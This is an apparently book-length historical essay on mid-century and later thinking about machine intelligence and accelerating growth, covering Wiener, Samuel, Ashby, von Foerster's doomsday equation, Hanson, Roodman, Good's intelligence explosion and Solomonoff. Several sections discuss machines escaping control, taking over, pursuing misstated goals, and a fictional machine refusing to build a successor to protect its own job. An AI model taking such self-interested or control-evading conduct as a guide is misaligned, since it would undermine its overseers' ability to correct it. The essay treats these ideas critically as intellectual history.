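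Wiener's most alarming example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. No one could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to train it on a war game instead. If the game's rules for victory left out something the country cared about, such as its own survival, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

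The paper also contains a weaker argument. Slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master. He concluded that better machines would bring closer the takeover that the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century. But unlike the paw, which causes a disaster without wanting anything, a slave has a life and wishes of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have them.

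### Keeping a person in the loop

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that badly stated purposes usually do little harm because people pursue goals in stages and can turn back if they dislike the results so far. They don't need to describe the goal perfectly at the start. But if engineers build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over.

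Wiener also did not think that failsafe devices were enough, because they offer little protection against a danger that nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump so that it empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only if the engineer already knows that it might explode.

Wiener's remedy was to divide the work between people and machines. A translation machine could offer several versions of a sentence and leave the choice to an expert, who would also teach the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. A diagnostic machine could point out symptoms and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. He worried that people would not keep to this arrangement. Some, whom he called gadget worshippers, wanted to shift responsibility for dangerous decisions onto machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger of machines getting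 the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness".

People may skip checks to gain speed as well as out of laziness. Checking every step slows the machine to a human pace and gives up much of the advantage of using it, so a company or an army that drops the checks may get ahead of one that keeps them. Wiener's account of businesses seeking immediate profit suggests that many would drop them, and he offered no way to prevent it.

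In the book, Wiener gave another reason to distrust learning from past records. He thought that the rules of the economic "game" changed in important ways every ten years or so. Steel production figures, for example, change their meaning whenever someone invents a competing material or a new use for steel. There were also no experts in atomic war, because no one had fought one in which both sides used the weapons. A machine that learned from old records could therefore go wrong for the same reason as a human forecaster and would act on its mistake much faster.

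Finally, Wiener described how machines might reproduce. Engineers could feed random electrical noise into a machine whose internal structure they did not know and compare its output with that of standard components. They would use the results to set the dials on an adjustable machine until it behaved like the original. Because the copies would be slightly inaccurate and later copies would inherit the differences, natural selection could in principle act on machines. Wiener presented this as proof that machines could reproduce this way, but he did not predict that they would.

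### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

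Even if all of this is right, Wiener's point about speed still holds, because an obedient machine can act faster than anyone can correct it. The monkey's paw example depends on obedience, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly will also follow the mistakes in them. The bottle factory, for example, bankrupts its owner by doing what he programmed it to do.

The claim that machines can surpass their makers also holds up if it refers to performance. Samuel knew the rules by which his program learned but not everything it would learn from them, just as someone can know the rules of long division without knowing the answer to every division. Wiener made roughly this reply in *God and Golem, Inc.* If Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, yet it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was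 no expert at checkers and could win again after some instruction and practice.

Samuel did weaken the comparison of machines with slaves. If a machine has no will, it cannot resent its owner or plot against him. This leaves only the "subsidiary intentions", which may be more troublesome than Samuel allowed. A program whose purpose is to win a war game might derive the aim of sacrificing a city, although no programmer specified it. Still, that is another case of a badly stated purpose, and it doesn't support the idea that intelligence by itself makes a machine disobedient.

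Wiener and Samuel had once been closer on this point. Samuel noted in 1981 that Wiener had written in the early 1950s that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. Samuel thought this was still true, but that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

Two decades without a disaster were only weak evidence for that verdict, because Wiener had warned about machines that learned, acted quickly and had power over important affairs, and hardly any existed in 1981. Samuel's description of programming also fits today's large AI systems poorly. Engineers train these systems on enormous amounts of data and are often surprised by what the systems do, so it is hard to argue that the programmers specified all the intentions in advance.

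### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already attacked the idea that a machine can do no more than its designer. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that hardly anyone has an IQ above 150 and that no one in the tests he cited scored above 200. He compared people who hope for a genius to solve society's problems with Romans who might have tried to breed stronger slaves. The real advance in physical power came when engineers learned to use the power in nature. A modern workman could control a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times what his muscles supply. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give someone an IQ of a million. IQ scores only compare people with one another, so the figure has no clear meaning, but it shows his ambition.

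Ashby's central claim was that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy, so a mathematician is remarkable for rejecting the wrong ones. A child doodling mathematical symbols could write down a correct equation by accident, and Ashby calculated that the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

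People can also select in two stages, so that a small selection brings about a much larger one. A gardener who chooses a sieve makes one choice, and the sieve then separates thousands of stones from the soil. Ashby measured the effect in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he knows two plumbers and decides to call Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

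Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four connected units, each with a needle that affected the others. When the needles strayed from their central positions, the machine tried new internal settings, drawn from a table of random numbers, until all four were stable again. Ashby had specified only what counted as success, and did not know which of the roughly 300,000 combinations he had supplied would work.

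This shows that a designer need not know the answer a machine will find, but not that the machine is more intelligent. Looking up a number in an alphabetical directory takes little thought, however many numbers it contains, so the size of a selection is a poor measure of its difficulty. Difficulty depends largely on how long the search takes, and Ashby spent the second half of his paper on that problem.

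A thief may need 10,000 tries to open a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each, but no more than 40 if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. Ashby's own example was a machine with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe, even at a million tests per microsecond. If the machine could settle each part separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

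Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would often break up in this way, though he admitted that no one had explored the question adequately. Wages, prices and employment all affect one another, which is a reason to doubt it. His more general point, that searches rarely start from nothing, is better supported. Past knowledge rules out many possibilities, and a good model allows quick tests, as when astronomers located Neptune by calculation instead of searching the whole sky.

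A faster search would not remove Wiener's problem. Ashby imagined asking the machine for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A government could meet the employment target by conscripting the unemployed, and the income target by printing money until £500 bought almost nothing. Ashby's designer must state the goal but does not have to know the solution, and a more powerful search is more likely to find a solution that the designer forgot to exclude. In Ashby's paper people build the amplifier, but the British mathematician I. J. Good later asked what would happen if machines designed their own successors. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

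## Growth that speeds itself up

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines would design better machines in a feedback loop. Other writers thought human history already contained a similar loop, and looked for it in data on population and economic output.

An early hint appeared in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that the acceleration made history seem to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which people could not go on living as they had before.

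Ulam gave no date for this and did not mention intelligent machines. It is unclear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity", but both were mathematicians and knew its technical meaning. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, where it grows without limit. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and its behaviour depends on the direction of approach. Taken strictly, "essential singularity" describes a future that could go almost anywhere, which is different from infinite growth, though they may have been speaking loosely.

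Von Neumann placed unusual trust in history as a guide. Ulam wrote that his detailed knowledge of it shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was originally defined. Most of his guesses about the Second World War came true, but he also thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after it, and none came. Analytic continuation gives no value at an essential singularity, so his way of forecasting would have to stop at a singularity in history.

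### The doomsday equation

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois calculated a date for a singularity in world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts with *a*, the yearly births minus deaths per member of a population. A population of N grows by *a* × N each year. If *a* stays constant, growth is exponential. In a bottle of fruit flies, *a* falls as the flies multiply and compete for food, so the population levels off.

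The authors argued that people might be different because they can communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and a higher *a*. They wrote this assumption as

a = a0 × N^(1/k),

where a0 and k are constants to estimate from the data. Multiplying by N gives the yearly growth of the population:

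dN/dt = a0 × N^(1 + 1/k).

To solve this, divide both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrate. The result is that N^(−1/k), which gets smaller as the population gets larger, falls in a straight line over time. It reaches zero in some year t0, when N becomes infinite. Rearranging gives

N = K / (t0 − t)^k,

where K is another constant, equal to (k/a0)^k. If k is exactly 1, this is the same kind of hyperbola as 20 / (20 − t), with different numbers.

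The team fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day. The best fit was t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990, with a typical error of about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to population.

The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. It was also von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. The predicted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so he could have chosen almost any day.

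For 1960, the formula starts with the 66.87 years left until doomsday. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people.

| Year | Years left | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 27 | 7.9 |

The formula also implies that each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before t0. For the population to double, (t0 − t)^0.99 has to halve, which takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/0.99), or 0.503, of that time. (The paper gives 0.445, which does not follow from its own equation and looks like a slip.) Starting in 1960, the first doubling would take 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8.

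"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that the pattern was very old. With the right population figures, it said, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also ran the formula backwards, which placed a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

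The formula fits badly even at the start of their own data, giving about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas modern estimates range from roughly 170 to 300 million. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) used figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential and very slow, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev similarly told an Austrian news agency that the model fits from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

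The hyperbola describes roughly three centuries well, and Charlemagne lived long before that period. According to Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall makes the same point by imagining an observer in 200 BCE. Extending the trends of the Neolithic period, that observer would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### A thermostat for births

Von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that he was using the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He and his students did not expect famine, because technology had kept food supplies in step with population for a hundred generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death."

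Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady as a thermostat does temperature. A population stays constant when births equal deaths. If people live for 50 years on average, one in fifty dies each year, so one baby must be born per fifty people. Nobody wanted to shorten lives, so the peoplo-stat had to control births. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought finding a way to keep the population constant mattered more than which level people chose.

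This is a standard cybernetic solution, in which negative feedback checks a loop of positive feedback. Like a thermostat, it needs someone to set the target and a way to enforce it. The paper listed laws and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, but did not say who would set the target. It also mentioned space travel, with the joke that the travellers could not have a permit to come back.

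The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers to see whether he had coercion in mind. He found a letter from a Nova Scotia woman, pregnant again in middle age, who wrote that overpopulation would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern admits that this does not settle what the article meant, but he found no writing in which von Foerster called for force.

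Events came closer to the woman's view than to the peoplo-stat. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. China's government limited family size by law, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children as fewer babies died, contraception improved, and more women went to school and took paid work. People controlled their numbers, as von Foerster hoped, but no one set a global target.

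### Why the curve looked right for so long

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that *Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The three authors signed spirited replies, but MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote them alone. Von Foerster mistook one joking letter for an attack and had to rewrite his answer at the last moment.

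Demographers objected that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes, a point that The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats. The objection is correct, but the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in the last year and a half, so the objection proves only that the formula must fail by the middle of 2025. The fastest-growing populations on record have rarely added more than about 4% a year through births alone. That is a more realistic limit, and the formula reaches it in 2002. Neither limit shows that the formula had to fail in the 1960s.

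In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Instead, the world's population exceeded the forecast for three decades. In 1987 Umpleby, an American cybernetician, published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The actual figures dropped below the formula's predictions only in the mid-1990s.

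But the growth rate had shown much earlier that the formula was failing. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in 1963, when the formula implied only about 1.5%, so the real population rose above the predicted one. After that the real rate fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the 1970s. The real population stayed above the prediction for about another twenty years. In 1990 the formula's total was still accurate to within about 5%, even though growth had stopped accelerating a generation before.

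Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, has said that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right. 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, which reports the remark, puts the current population at about 8.3 billion. 13 November passed normally, and the United Nations expects roughly 10 billion people at the century's end.

Researchers still fit curves to population. Yakovenko finds that the figures have begun to depart from the hyperbola and now indicate a peak in 2030. An earlier version, Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put the peak at slightly more than 8 billion. The UN projects a much higher peak, and the world is still adding some 70 million people a year, so births would have to fall very fast for Yakovenko to be right.

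### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians' email list, drew a different lesson from the same history. He proposed that growth stays roughly exponential for a very long era, which he called a growth mode, and then jumps to a much faster rate, rather than accelerating all the time.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of this period, so the economist Brad De Long had estimated it from population, assuming that people nearly always lived close to subsistence. The early figures are therefore population estimates converted into output. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates based partly on genetics.

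He tried two ways of combining the modes. One adds the exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, uses an extra number for each transition to set how sharp or gradual it is. A transition is sharp when the new way of life replaces the old one, as farming replaced hunting on the same land, and gradual when each helps the other. For example, better farming freed workers for factories, and the factories made better tools for farmers.

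| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Hanson included brain size as a reference, although it doesn't measure economic output, because he thought a human economy had to wait for an animal with hands and a large enough brain. In his preferred model, the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster than brain size had, the farming economy about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy.

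If another jump of similar size happened, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson illustrated this with a new growth mode that becomes barely noticeable in 2041. By 2047, output would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

A made-up economy shows how such a jump could happen without any single dramatic event. Suppose old industries produce 100 units and double their output every 15 years, while a new industry produces 1 unit and doubles every year. In the first year the economy grows by 5.7%, compared with 4.7% without the new industry. After seven years the new industry produces almost as much as the old ones. After fifteen years the old industries produce 200 units and the new one produces nearly 33,000, so the whole economy doubles about once a year.

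Someone could have seen this coming by watching the new industry, but would have had little warning from total output alone. Hanson therefore suggested looking for things that already grow at the speed of the next mode. The number of scientific journals, for instance, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Computer hardware was doubling every one or two years when he wrote, a trend that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for dated forecasts. But many things grow fast while they are small, and Hanson acknowledged that nearly all of them slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy. Fast growth alone therefore does not show that an industry will be an exception.

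### How little two or three jumps can show

Hanson's model fits the past better than a hyperbola does. Its average error is 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so some of the improvement is expected. A better test is to predict figures that were not used to build the model, which Hanson tried by using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the actual figure was 37-fold. These results are respectable, but the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test did not involve predicting a jump from the era before it.

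Hanson predicted a new growth mode from the sizes of past jumps. There are two in the human economy, or three if brain growth counts. He assumed that the size of each jump is an independent draw from the same distribution. A fourth jump is then equally likely to have any rank in size among the four, so it has only an even chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the first three. With two earlier jumps, the chance is one in three. Even on these assumptions, the next doubling time therefore has at best an even chance of falling in the narrow range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

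The choice of model matters at least as much. With the simple sum, the same method gives a doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past jump it uses as a guide. The predicted dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, the simple sum puts the next transition in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and the preferred model puts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Three of these seven dates had passed before Hanson finished the paper.

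In the preferred model, industry overtakes the old economy in 2020, when growth should be the average of the farming and industrial rates. That average is about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every twelve and a half years. World output actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The predicted acceleration has not yet happened, though a slower transition or a longer industrial doubling time would make the model fit.

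None of this rules out another jump. The industrial revolution would have been just as hard to predict from the single jump to farming, and it happened anyway. Hanson's history does show that a thousand years of steady growth does not guarantee another thousand. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson is suitably careful, claiming only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the century, with a doubling time he now measured in days.

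### More people, more ideas

Hanson described the jumps but did not fully explain what caused them. In 1993 the American economist Michael Kremer had already offered an explanation for acceleration, which starts from the fact that using an idea does not use it up. A loaf is gone once someone eats it, but any number of farmers can copy a better plough once one of them has invented it. Ten times as many people should produce about ten times as many inventions, and each invention can help all of them.

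Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's observation that population grows until food runs short. More people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If each person has the same chance of a useful invention, the growth rate is proportional to the population. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, but Kremer explained it by invention, which is easier to test than coalitions against nature.

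Kremer also compared regions that had been isolated from one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If technology depends on the number of people who can share ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, and they had. Eurasia had the most advanced technology, the Americas had cities and farming, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had a still smaller set of tools. The comparison covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers, but it supports the theory with a kind of evidence that another fitted curve could not provide.

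The theory also explains why doomsday did not come. People in rich countries, and later in most others, stopped turning extra output into extra children and became richer instead. Invention continued, but it no longer led to a larger population of inventors, so the feedback loop broke.

### What later economists found

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied modern statistics to the problem. He modelled world output since 10,000 BCE with a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy:

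growth rate = s × (output)^B.

Roodman then added depreciation and continual random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay an invention by centuries. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. His best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46%.

An economy like this reaches infinity at a finite date, and the median date in Roodman's model was 2047. If the model is right, the probability that this never happens is about one in 10^69. The chance that its equation leaves out something important is far greater than that, and Roodman did not treat infinity as a real possibility. He presented the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the broad historical record that people could compare with more detailed knowledge of the present.

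As with population, the long-run curve implies faster growth than the economy has recently had. If we ignore shocks and depreciation, the time to infinity is 1 / (B × growth rate). To reach infinity 28 years after 2019, the economy would already have to be growing by about 6.5% a year, but it grew by about 3.7% a year over the previous two decades.

Roodman replied that economists find steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, but standard models produce steady growth only if economists assume it. Horii (2025) similarly argues in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that for output to grow exponentially for ever, the benefits that one firm's innovation brings to others usually need to have exactly the right strength. Growth explodes if they are slightly too strong and fades if they are slightly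 too weak. Studies of individual firms and products give no reason to expect this balance.

Other economists doubt that productivity has grown exponentially at all. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, roughly the output people get from a given amount of labour and capital. He found that it rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity rises by 2 points a year, for example, it grows by 2% a year when it is at 100 but by only 1% when it reaches 200. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and these increases resemble Hanson's jumps on a much smaller scale. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts fit additive growth better than exponential growth.

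These results concern something different from Roodman's, so both may be right even though they look like opposites. Roodman studied total output over twelve thousand years, during most of which more output meant more people. Philippon and his colleagues studied productivity, mostly in the period after that link had weakened. Quite possibly, growth accelerated while the link was strong, and its percentage rate has been falling since the link weakened. If so, the long acceleration will not resume by itself, and it is unclear whether anything could restore the link.

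### Whether machines could close the loop

Roodman thought that if output does greatly increase, AI is the most plausible cause. Greater wealth no longer leads to population growth, but it can buy more computers, and if computers can do research, they can help make the next generation of computers cheaper or better. Hanson had also built a model of an economy in which computers replace most human labour, and reported that the economy's doubling time might fall to a year or less.

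Suppose machines can do every job, including research and building more machines, and that they put everything they make into expanding. If each machine produces a tenth of its cost every year, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. Suppose also that each time the stock grows tenfold, the extra researchers discover how to double each machine's output. At 10% a year, growing tenfold takes 23 years. At 20% it takes 11.5 years, and at 40% it takes less than 6. However many of these periods there are, they never add up to more than 46 years, so this economy too is heading for a singularity.

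Each discovery in this example needs ten times as many machines as the last, so ideas get much harder to find, but growth still accelerates because the machines multiply faster and faster. Roodman made the same point about his own model, in reply to evidence that research has been yielding less and less for the money. Difficulty would have to rise far more steeply to prevent an explosion. If the required increase went from tenfold to a hundredfold and then to ten-thousandfold, the wait between discoveries would stay at 23 years. Growth would still speed up, but it would not reach infinity at any finite date.

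The assumption that machines can do every job is much more fragile. If a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test on patients, designing it instantly by machine would shorten the process by only a tenth. Power stations, mines and anything else that research needs in large amounts could cause similar delays if they take a long time to build. Each remaining human job or scarce material would matter more as everything else sped up. Roodman also pointed to a worse possibility, in which the economy grows so large that it destroys a natural resource it depends on and then collapses.

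Past growth rates cannot show which of these would happen, because people did all the inventing in every earlier era. Nor can they be used to estimate how long a clinical trial will take or how many chip factories a machine workforce could build in a year. A more useful way to judge whether AI will restart the acceleration is to trace the money from sales to computers to research and back to sales, and find where more spending stops producing more of what the next step needs. For thousands of years more food had led to more children, and von Foerster's loop failed when it no longer did.

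## Machines that design better machines

Decades before economists included computers in their growth models, a few mathematicians described a loop in which clever machines build cleverer ones. This idea grew out of a simpler one, that machines would one day overtake people.

### Turing's radio talk

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told BBC radio listeners that engineers might build a machine that learned from experience, much as a child does. He thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people would at some stage have to expect the machines to take control, as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear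 was probably mistaken, since intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

Turing's machines live longer than people and converse better, but his argument doesn't require them to redesign themselves. An immortal mathematician could go on learning for centuries with the same brain. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea that machines could design better machines.

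### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) supposed that someone had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million. He argued that people could then use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. They would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

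The best-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would end up far less intelligent than the machines.

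A book extract on Gizmodo calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". It is simple, but Good left out several premises that a proof would need. With those premises included, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good stated this as a forecast, and thought it more likely than not before the year 2000.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. He stated this outright.
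3. The machine can therefore design one better than itself. He inferred this from his definition.
4. The machine will do so. Good defended this briefly. In a science fiction story he knew, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.
5. A more intelligent machine is also a better designer, so each machine passes the advantage on. He assumed this.
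6. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. He assumed this too.
7. No ceiling on intelligence stops the process early. He left this out in 1965, although he had discussed it three years before.

A machine that meets Good's definition might not be able to improve on itself. Good compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of engineers would probably have spent decades building it. It could outdo every engineer in the world individually and still be unable to outdo all of them together.

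The assumption about difficulty matters even more. Good's definition is consistent with gains that shrink from one machine to the next and with gains that stay constant. If the first machine designs a successor that is 20% better, which designs one 10% better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, the machines keep improving forever but never become even 1.5 times as good as the first. If every gain is 20%, the thirty-eighth successor is about a thousand times as good as the first.

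In 1959 Good had guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to "the critical size". The phrase suggests a nuclear chain reaction. In a lump of uranium below its critical size, each atom that splits causes fewer than one other to split on average, so the reaction dies out. An intelligence explosion likewise needs each improvement to lead to at least one more of similar size. Good could not calculate whether this would happen, but he concluded that the change would be quick when it came. He wanted researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because gradual progress there would give people time to adapt.

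### Good's evidence on difficulty

Good came closest to addressing difficulty when he answered the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

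Good (1962) had given a reason for this kind of optimism in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form, so the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton or better. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one.

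This is some evidence, since the difference between an average person and Newton does seem small beside the difference between a person and a lizard. But it covers only intelligence up to that of the cleverest humans. It can't show how hard it would be to go further, because nobody has seen a brain more intelligent than that.

Good also considered that there might be a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a company or a country can become too large to run. In that case he placed his hopes for explosive progress in "specially bred men and women", much as Haldane had in 1924. He doubted there was a ceiling, though, and suggested that if machines reached one, the specially bred geniuses might remove it.

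### The design and its price

Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network working alongside an ordinary computer. The human cortex has billions of neurons that work at the same time, so the machine would also need many parts working at once. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny short-range radios, each pair tuned to the same frequency.

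The machine would learn by reward and punishment, like a child. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that went unused for a long time would have a small chance of moving down. Good wanted the chances to be small because the machine would be useless if its connections changed too quickly. Today's leading AI systems are also large neural networks that engineers train partly by reinforcement.

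He estimated that simulating every neuron in a human brain, at $10 each, would cost about $100 billion. To judge whether this was worth it, he used another author's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", which was more than a hundred thousand years of world economic output at the time. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

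The megakeynes was partly a joke, but Good added a serious caveat that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might make humanity redundant or give it a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

### A docile machine

I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after this machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

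This proviso is nearly circular. People would need the machine's advice to control it, but they could rely on that advice only if the machine were already docile. Still, a machine that starts out docile might help its owners keep it that way. Even then, the first machine would have to design docile successors, and they would have to do the same. A small error could be passed on through every generation, along with the improvements.

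In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener's story of the monkey's paw shows why this is harder than it sounds, since someone has to define what counts as serving human beings. In 1962 Good also proposed a political safeguard, a single machine under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, but he did not consider that they might join together against both governments.

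### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, wrote equations for the loop in which machines design better machines. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) began with seven milestones, the first of which had already been reached.

| Milestone | Meaning | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting on artificial intelligence | 1956 |
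| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
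| F | Machines with the capacity of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
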